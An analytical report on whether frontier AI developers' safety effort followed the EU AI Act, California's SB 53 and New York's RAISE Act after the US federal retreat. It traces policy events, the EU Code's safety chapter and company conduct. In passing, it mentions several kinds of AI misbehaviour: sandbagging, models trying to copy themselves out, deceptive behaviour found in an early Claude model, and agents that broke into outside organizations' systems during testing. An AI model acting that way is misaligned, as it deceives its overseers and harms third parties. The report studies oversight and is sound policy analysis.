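# EU and US state AI law after the federal retreat: did developers' safety effort follow the remaining threats?

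## The federal retreat and the rules that remained

Frontier AI regulation governs companies that build the most capable AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It deals mainly with severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a large cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. Until January 2025 the US federal government was preparing such rules. It then dropped the plans, and for well over a year the legal pressure on developers came mostly from the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

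That sequence allows a rough test of the old suspicion that companies restrain themselves when they think a government will otherwise restrain them. If the suspicion is right, safety effort (what a company does, rather than promises, to reduce severe risks from its models) should have fallen after the federal retreat, except where European or state law still posed a threat.

### How Washington withdrew

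The main federal measure was President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety-test results to the Commerce Department. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to put those reports on a regular schedule, but it had not finalized it when Biden left office.

Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*). On 23 January 2025 he signed a replacement. Its two main instructions to officials were to write an "AI Action Plan" for keeping American dominance in the field, and to review, change or revoke existing policies that stood in the way of innovation, according to a law firm's summary (Gilbert, 2025, *Executive Order*). The permanent reporting rule was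 still a draft, so what changed for developers that month was mostly the prospect of stricter regulation later. This makes the episode useful for testing the theory, which is about how developers respond to that prospect.

The states now became the most likely source of new American rules, and Republicans in Congress tried to block those rules through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. They attached a moratorium on state AI laws, ten years long in the House version, to the 2025 budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. That November, House Republican leaders sought to use the annual defense authorization act for another attempt, according to Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Trump supported them on social media, calling for one federal standard. Congress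 passed the defense act without a preemption provision.

Trump then directed federal agencies to act against state AI laws. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his order of 11 December, described Biden's measure as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The attorney general was to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws and refer them to the task force, and states with such laws could lose some of their federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, was to explain when consumer protection law could override a state's AI rules.

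### What the campaign against state laws achieved

Rather little happened in court. The Justice Department set up the task force on 9 January 2026, in a memo it pointed out to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026). The FTC's guidance, the Commerce Department's list and the broadband conditions were due by 11 March, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in late April that agencies had not completed or publicly announced any of them. The Commerce Department's list was still missing on 22 June, according to a Washington Legal Foundation commentary (WLF, 2026).

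Developers had reason to think the evaluation's list might include the frontier safety laws. In *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, the law firm Baker Botts counted both SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the evaluation could cover. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that two Republican House members, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, wrote to the commerce secretary on 19 February asking for the RAISE Act to be included.

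On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop Colorado's SB24-205, a law against discrimination by algorithms that help decide on mortgages, school admissions and job applications. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order. The case did not concern catastrophic risk, and no federal suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act had surfaced by the end of November 2026.

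Colorado's governor still signed a milder replacement for the state's AI law on 14 May, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It is hard to tell how much federal pressure contributed, because efforts in Colorado to amend and delay the law were already under way. Federal influence is clearer in Utah, where Republican state representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill after the White House called it unfixable. Under the bill, AI developers would have had to make their safety protocols public, tell the state about incidents and protect whistleblowers. Fiefia intends to bring it back next session, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

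The federal campaign seems to have narrowed state lawmaking but not stopped it. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that 29 states had enacted AI legislation so far that year, and suggested that federal efforts may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws more than the number of laws passed. Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill. A developer in early 2026 could therefore reasonably expect fewer new state laws than it might have feared a year earlier, but the existing laws in California and New York were untouched.

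Congress had not passed preemption by 2 December 2026. The closest thing to a preemption bill was the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have suspended state laws on frontier models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have created federal duties on much the same subjects, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification organizations. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but, as written, worse than nothing because its preemption was so sweeping.

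The pair's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. With Democrats due to take over the House in January 2027, Broadband Breakfast expects the bill to be rewritten along those lines.

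A president cannot cancel a state law by instructing his own staff, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has made that point against each of the administration's moves. But a company deciding in 2025 how much to spend on compliance had to guess whether the law would still be in force in two years. It was therefore rational to discount the state threat somewhat, even though the laws did survive.

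### Washington's partial return

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a model named Mythos with unprecedented hacking abilities. According to Bullock, administration officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI began to address them after the announcement.

The first formal result was Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Trump ordered agencies to strengthen the government's own systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on security. The order also called for a voluntary framework through which developers would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed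 any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive to suspend access by foreign nationals to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig recounts in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The administration relaxed the controls at the end of the month, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Meanwhile, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that under pressure from the administration it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that the company did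 not want such a process to become the long-term default.

The Center for American Progress reported in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that officials had finalized the voluntary framework in early August and declined to release it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The center is a liberal think tank critical of the administration, but the events of June support its main point. A government that can take a company's best product off the market at short notice has leverage, whether or not it issues licenses.

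If a developer tested a new model more carefully from June 2026 onward, an outsider would struggle to tell whether it was responding to the EU, California or the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department is a much weaker explanation for conduct before June, so the seventeen months from January 2025 to May 2026 are the cleaner period for the test. But if Bullock is right about the change of mood, developers may have sensed a federal threat returning in April or May, so their conduct in those two months is somewhat less reliable evidence.

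### The three laws

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The duties are heavier for models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes such harm is possible from models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Companies can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies.

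California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and requires developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties are broadly like California's. New York's attorney general has already created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026).

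The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers of those models until 2 August 2026. SB 53 was in force for only the last five of the cleaner period's seventeen months, and the RAISE Act for none of them. The period is therefore better evidence of how companies behave when penalties are approaching than of how they behave once a regulator can impose them. Later conduct fills part of that gap, but it also reflects federal pressure.

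### Self-regulation under threat

The hypothesis comes from environmental economics. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli, in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), modelled a polluter that bargains with a regulator. If the talks fail, a legislature may impose a mandate. If p is the probability that it does and C is what the mandate would cost the company, the company's expected cost of refusing a deal is p × C. It will accept any voluntary program that costs less.

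Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mandate would cost a company $100 million and the company sees a 50% chance of it being imposed. The company should be willing to spend up to $50 million on voluntary measures that would prevent it. If the chance drops to 10%, it should be willing to spend only up to $10 million, although the pollution is just as harmful. In Segerson and Miceli's model, how much pollution is cleaned up depends on how strong the threat is and which side has the bargaining power. When the threat is weak, a voluntary deal can achieve less cleanup than a law would have.

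John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett made a similar argument in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), but their model involves no negotiation. Citizens who want regulation must first make the effort to inform themselves and organize. By cleaning up somewhat before they do, companies can reduce what citizens would gain from a law until a campaign is no longer worth the effort. Using data on toxic chemical releases in American states, the economists found that an increased threat of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, led companies to cut their releases. The evidence is suggestive, but states with more conservationists also have more customers and neighbors who dislike pollution, and companies may have been responding to them directly.

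Companies act early to prevent a regulation, or to soften one they cannot stop. Their effort should therefore fall when the regulatory threat falls and continue where the threat remains. Regulatory threat here means the prospect that a government will impose costs on a company by enforcing a law or passing a new one. Its size is roughly the likelihood of those costs times their amount, the p × C above.

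The theory is harder to apply to AI than to toxic chemicals. The care that goes into testing a model has no unit of measurement, unlike a solvent, which can be weighed. By the end of 2025, it was also too late to forestall most of the laws in question. Once a law has passed, a company makes a related but different calculation, comparing the cost of complying with the likely penalty for not complying. And when a threat applies to a whole industry, each company is tempted to rely on its rivals to avert it. This last point suggests that the theory should work better for laws that single out a company's own conduct than for a vague prospect of industry-wide legislation.

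With those cautions, three predictions follow.

If the hypothesis is right, companies with more exposure should put in more safety effort. Exposure is how much a company stands to lose under a given law, judged by whether the law covers it, its sales and staff in the territory, and the size of the maximum penalty. If a company with little at stake in Europe or California put in as much safety effort as one with a great deal at stake, that would count against the hypothesis.

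Effort should also rise near enforcement dates, with new frameworks, extra staff and fuller reports clustering around August 2025, January 2026, August 2026 and January 2027. Some clustering would happen by coincidence, because companies publish reports when they launch models, which they do often. A change that coincides with a legal deadline but not a product launch is therefore stronger evidence.

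Finally, a company responding only to the law would concentrate its effort on what regulators check. If a law requires a published document, the company would produce it and put less effort into whatever officials don't inspect. This is the most worrying of the predictions for safety, because a law could appear to succeed without reducing risk.

Developers could behave the same way for other reasons. Customers such as banks and hospitals may insist on test results whatever the law requires. Companies may also fear liability under ordinary law, and they have reason to. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General announced a suit accusing OpenAI of endangering the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. A reputation for recklessness can drive away users, recruits and investors. Some founders and researchers sincerely believe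 the technology is dangerous and would spend on safety even if no law required it. From June 2026, developers also face federal pressure.

Some predictions separate these rival explanations better than others. A company with large European sales has more to fear from the AI Act, but it also has more European customers to please, so a link between exposure and safety effort could come from either legal pressure or customer demand. Timing is better evidence, because neither a customer such as a hospital nor a researcher acting on conscience has a particular reason to want a safety document by 1 January 2026.

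Outsiders cannot see most of what a company does about safety, so any judgment has to rest on what shows. Five kinds of conduct are visible often enough to compare:

- Published safety frameworks and model reports. A safety framework is a company's written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. A model report, which many companies call a system card, covers the capabilities, risks and safeguards of a single model. Both are easy to date and to compare, and also easy to produce without changing anything else.
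- Testing before release. The questions here are whether the company or an outside evaluator looked for dangerous capabilities before the public got the model, how much time the testers had, and whether a bad result ever delayed a launch.
- Incident reporting. A company can tell a regulator or the public promptly when something goes wrong, or it can wait for someone else to find out. A low count of reports is ambiguous, since careful companies and secretive ones may both have few.
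- Promises kept or dropped. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for instance, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks. A promise that a company made under the old federal threat and abandoned after January 2025 is close to what the hypothesis predicts, provided that no surviving law required the same thing.
- Steps to reduce exposure. A company can lobby for preemption, sue a state as xAI did in Colorado, refuse a voluntary code or keep a product out of a market. In the terms of the model, all of these shrink p × C without making any AI system safer, and a company may well do them alongside real safety work.

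## The companies that signed the EU Code in full

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral all signed every chapter of the EU Code in the summer of 2025, about half a year after the US federal government dropped its own plans. If a surviving legal threat keeps safety effort up, these six companies are a natural place to look for the effect. But a company already doing most of what the Code requires could sign and change nothing, so a signature alone is weak evidence. It is more useful to compare each company's conduct before and after July 2025.

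### What a signature brings

The binding duties are in the AI Act, not the Code. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the Code sets out procedures for meeting them.

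A company that declines to sign the Code must still obey the Act, but complying is less convenient. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways. In its questions and answers for possible signatories, the Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. Other companies must explain their own measures to the AI Office, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories could also expect smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Act gives some basis for that, since the Commission must consider a company's commitments under a code of practice when it sets a fine.

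Signing the Code does not give a company immunity. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), the independent experts who drafted the safety chapter, wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

Signing also imposed little burden at first. Fines were still a year away, and the AI Office said it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. A company could also withdraw its signature at any time. In the p × C model, signing lowered the expected penalty right away and postponed much of the work of complying.

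Some 26 companies signed in the first round, Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. A later list from the European Commission has 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Many of the companies listed are small or specialized firms with no model in the systemic-risk class, so the safety chapter does not affect them.

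### The safety chapter, step by step

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter's full text and a statement by its drafters, who assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models.

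A signatory first writes a safety framework that defines tiers of risk, describes the safeguards needed at each tier, and estimates when its models will reach the next one. The framework must be final at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework's approval. It must also review the framework at least once a year, including any failures to follow it.

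The company then identifies the risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory:

- helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- humans losing control of the model
- enabling large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do

It must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and write scenarios for how each could happen.

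The company then analyses the risks by testing the model, working out how harm could occur and estimating how likely and how severe it would be. Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, at least as well as a relevant attacker could, and must guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Where appropriate, they should have access to a version with few or no safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most tests.

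Then the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company may not proceed until it has added safeguards and assessed the model again, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on sale. This is the strongest commitment in the chapter, but its weakness is that the company writes the criteria. The company must justify them, base them on measurable capabilities and include a safety margin, but no regulator sets a numerical limit. Two signatories could therefore reach different decisions about equally capable models and both be following the Code.

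Safeguards can include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring what users ask and what the model answers, training the model to refuse some requests, and releasing it to vetted users first. They must withstand attempts to get around them. On security, the Code requires a company to plan for an outside group about as capable as ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. It must also plan for insiders, including AI models trying to copy themselves out. The security duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, so the exemption will cover more models as downloadable ones improve.

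The company must put all of this in a model report and get it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify the decision to release the model and state what would make that justification fail. It also contains the test results, at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and an outline of the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, it may allow up to 15 extra business days for the full report, as long as the company sends the main justification without delay. The company must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

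Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with the same sort of access, time and resources as the company's own team. A company is exempt if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It is also exempt if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. Any model on the market before July 2025 can serve as that reference if the company knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The second exception is sensible for minor updates, but it also allows comparisons with models that were never fully assessed under the Code.

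The remaining commitments cover who inside the company is responsible for risk, how quickly it reports serious incidents, and what records it keeps. The public sees relatively little of the result, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove commercially sensitive material. A company could therefore be doing much more for the AI Office than its website shows, or sending the office much the same document it publishes.

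### Deadlines, powers and staff

Models released from 2 August 2025 had to comply immediately, while those already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from the first half of 2025, have the later deadline. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so it had to comply from release.

For the first year, the AI Office had to rely on persuasion. It received information from providers and held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" about how they assessed and reduced risk. The Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that formal powers began in August 2026. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) explains how these powers escalate. The AI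 Office can demand documents. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw it from the European market. A company can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, which the Commission can make legally binding.

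Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with less than €500 million in turnover, the €15 million limit applies. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. A 1% chance of a €9 billion fine has an expected cost of €90 million, which would pay for a great deal of testing. The Commission is unlikely to start near the maximum. When it gained similar powers over social media platforms in 2023, it opened proceedings against X within months but fined no platform in the first year.

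The likelihood of enforcement also depends on staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people at the end of July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole AI Office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The two figures may count different staff, but both are well below the 100 that the Code's drafters recommended for the safety unit. If the drafters were right that 5 to 15 companies would be covered, 36 people is about two to seven per company. That is enough to read a model report carefully and ask hard questions about it, but probably not enough to repeat the testing behind it.

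The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and this is the best source for the date. AFP's report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), dates the Commission's announcement to 1 September.

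The safety questions probably went to far fewer than 30 companies. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that, according to a Commission spokesman, more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Virkkunen was more specific in the interview behind Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, saying that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, while the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen did not name these developers or say how many there were. Mätzler likewise describes additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

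The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Some leading developers received none of these questions. Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that by October the EU was examining OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations.

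### Why the companies signed

Google signed the Code despite open reservations, saying it hoped the Code would promote Europeans' access to good AI tools. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but that the company remained concerned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI", as quoted by Kroet. He also objected to departures from existing copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that could expose trade secrets.

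Other companies were warmer about the Code. Anthropic said in its July 2025 announcement that the Code advanced principles of transparency, safety and accountability that it had long supported. OpenAI presented its signature alongside plans to expand in Europe. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that month that the company would probably sign, and he welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. Mistral's chief executive signed an open letter in early July asking the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years, and within days the company was among the first to say it would sign the Code.

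Companies are unlikely to say they signed because they feared a fine, so these statements are weak evidence of their motives. Google's and Mistral's conduct is more informative. Both wanted lighter rules but signed once it was clear that the rules were coming. A company would do this if it saw the AI Act as a real threat and the Code as the easiest way to deal with it. The American companies also signed despite their own government's disapproval. Bertuzzi reported that the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing them to sign. The customer explanation also remains plausible, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell AI services to European businesses, which would prefer a supplier on good terms with the regulator.

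### Frameworks and model reports before and after

How much the Code required these companies to change depends on what they were already doing. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed comparison of the Code's third draft with companies' public documents. It found a relevant passage from at least five companies for most of the draft's safety measures.

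The two findings are compatible because nearly every measure had a precedent somewhere, but a signatory has to adopt all of them together. A passage in a policy also doesn't prove that the company did what it described. Industry had resisted parts of the chapter during drafting, including the compute, engineering help and access that outside evaluators were to receive, which suggests that at least those parts would have required a change.

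Five of the six companies had safety frameworks before the Code existed. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions in 2023, and Google followed in May 2024. Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, just after Trump revoked Biden's order, to meet the Seoul pledge's deadline of a summit in Paris that month. Their timing is a small piece of evidence against the regulatory-threat hypothesis, because the American threat had just collapsed. The evidence is limited because European officials and experts were drafting the Code at the time, and its rough contents were widely known.

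Mistral also made the Seoul pledge, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did not include it in a March 2025 list of 12 companies with published frontier safety policies. Mistral is based in Paris and could hardly leave the European market, so by location it is the most exposed of the six. If exposure alone determined effort, its framework should not have been the one missing. Mistral does have fair excuses, since it is much smaller than its American rivals and its models were less capable and so posed less risk.

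Google revised its framework in September 2025, less than two months after signing, and added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks. The addition closely matches a risk that the Code requires signatories to assess. But Google credited its own research on how AI systems manipulate people, and it may have been preparing the change before the final Code appeared. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its own framework in April 2025. Because it signed the Code, it must still assess manipulation for the AI Office.

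In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions. As a signatory of the Code, it still may not release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. This is a real constraint, but it is looser than a pause with conditions fixed in advance, because Anthropic decides what counts as acceptable.

Model reports show a clearer difference, especially at Google. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model report, explaining that the release was experimental. It published a short report about three weeks later, but outside experts complained that it left out important safety results and did not mention Google's own safety framework. That delay is close to the maximum the Code would later allow, and a signatory can delay its report only if it has already sent the AI Office its reasons for considering the model safe.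 Calling a release experimental would probably not excuse a missing report, because the Act also covers models supplied free of charge.

Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It published a model report on launch day, along with a separate assessment of the model against the company's safety framework. Of the changes visible from outside, this one looks most like an effect of the Code, because it concerns a document the Code covers, came after the duties began, and corrected a specific failing. But Google had another reason to improve, since 60 British parliamentarians had publicly accused it in August 2025 of breaking its Seoul promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Embarrassment and the new legal duty both gave Google reason to publish on time, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

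The contrast is weaker at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a model report, saying it was not a frontier model, but it did publish reports for its most advanced models, including GPT-5 in August. Anthropic published a report of about 120 pages with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, more than two months before any European duty applied, and continued in much the same way after signing. Conviction, reputation or customers must therefore explain most of what Anthropic published.

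In July 2025, the month the Code appeared, Amazon published its first full assessment of a model under its own safety framework. The assessment, of Nova Premier, covered weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon tied it to its commitments at the Paris summit, so the timing alone doesn't show that it was preparing for the Code. Microsoft offers little to compare, because in 2025 it relied mainly on OpenAI's models and only began publicly testing its first large in-house language model that August.

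Few public statements credit the Code with a particular safety improvement. The strongest claim of influence comes from the regulator, the European Commission, which says that most of the relevant companies "have signed and are implementing" the Code and that its dialogues with them aim to improve how they assess and reduce risk. The Commission is well placed to know because it has seen documents that the public has not. But it also has an interest in reporting success, and it gives no example of a company adding a test or delaying a launch.

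### Outside testing and the agreements of late 2026

Some outside testing was well established before the Code. Apollo Research, a group that looks for deceptive behavior in AI models, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it. Anthropic published that advice in its model report and said it had addressed the problem in the final version. OpenAI also used outside testers, but the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some had recently been given only days to test, down from months. The Code now gives 20 business days as a suitable period.

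Outside testers got somewhat better access to models after the summer of 2025. OpenAI let METR see GPT-5's reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model produces while working toward an answer. It also answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro and named Apollo among several firms that had assessed the model. The Code requires this kind of testing and lists reasoning traces as one example of adequate access. Both companies had used outside testers before, so the change was one of degree.

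The agreements of autumn 2026 went further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had access similar to that of its own employees, an arrangement it compared to examiners working inside a bank. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

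The Code required some of this. Besides testing before release, a signatory has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable models once they are on the market, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators for what they publish, and it generally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. An agreement with METR or Apollo could help a company meet those duties.

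The Code does not, however, require a company to let outsiders work inside it with an employee's access. The outsiders it covers are evaluators who test models, and a developer could comply by giving several of them access to the model, enough computing power and a month to work. Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes well beyond that, and OpenAI's appears to as well, depending on how broad the agreed scopes are.

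The timing still leaves room for European influence. In August, the AI Office had asked leading developers about evaluators' access. On 14 October, Euronews reported that Virkkunen had again listed external evaluation among the subjects of the AI Office's requests, in remarks relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic made its announcement the next day. The two companies cannot have negotiated such agreements overnight, so the October remarks did not prompt them, but the August questions could have sped them up.

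But both companies had other reasons to want credible outsiders. The Star reports that in July both admitted their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing, which gave customers, the American government and Brussels less reason to trust the companies' own assurances. So although the agreements followed enforcement, the timing doesn't show that the Code caused them. The agreements also don't fit neatly with the prediction that companies responding to the law will do only what regulators check, because both did more than the text required, though on a subject the regulator had just started asking about.

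## Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code

Meta is the hardest case for the regulatory-threat hypothesis to explain. It earns close to a quarter of its revenue in Europe, and the AI Act's maximum fine would be nearly $5 billion, based on its 2024 revenue of about $165 billion. A company with that much at stake should have wanted to sign the EU Code, the easiest way to show compliance, but Meta refused.

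### The refusal and the Commission's answer

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that Meta would not sign it. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He argued that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures, which he did not name, went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

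According to Jackson's *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (2025), Kaplan also pointed to the "Stop the Clock" petition, in which 40 large businesses asked the EU to pause the rules. Earlier that month, a group whose members included Meta, Apple and Google had asked for a delay of at least two years, and the EU had refused.

BABL AI's *Meta Refuses to Sign EU's AI Code, Citing Legal Overreach* (2025) reports that the Commission still expected Meta to show compliance some other way, and that EU officials warned that companies outside the Code might face greater scrutiny. Little of that extra scrutiny has been visible. In October 2026, Euronews named two developers under EU examination, OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had signed the Code. The AI Office may well be pressing Meta in private, since it has not named the companies it sent questions to in August.

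Meta still had not signed the Code by 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission gained its power to fine, Tech Policy Press reported, and no later signature has come to light. In *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, De Biase (2026) noted on 1 August that Meta had, however, joined the voluntary European code on labelling AI-generated content that summer, despite its earlier ideological opposition to European rules and standards. The AI Act's new transparency duties took effect on 2 August. The hypothesis predicts this timing, but labelling has little to do with severe risks.

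### Safety documents before and after SB 53

Meta published its first safety framework on 3 February 2025, two weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Meta presented the framework as fulfilling the pledge it had made in Seoul in May 2024. The final Code was still five months away and SB 53 was not yet in its final form, so neither can have contributed much to Meta's decision to publish.

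Meta published less detail about individual models. The model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, covered weapons and cyberattack risks in a few paragraphs and gave few results. That September, days before California's governor signed SB 53, Meta's research lab published a full risk assessment with a small coding model, Code World Model. Meta had therefore produced such a report once, unprompted, but not yet for a flagship product.

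That changed in April 2026, when Meta replaced its framework on the 7th and launched Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI division, on the 8th. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a series of "Safety & Preparedness Reports" covering its risk assessments, test results and reasons for release.

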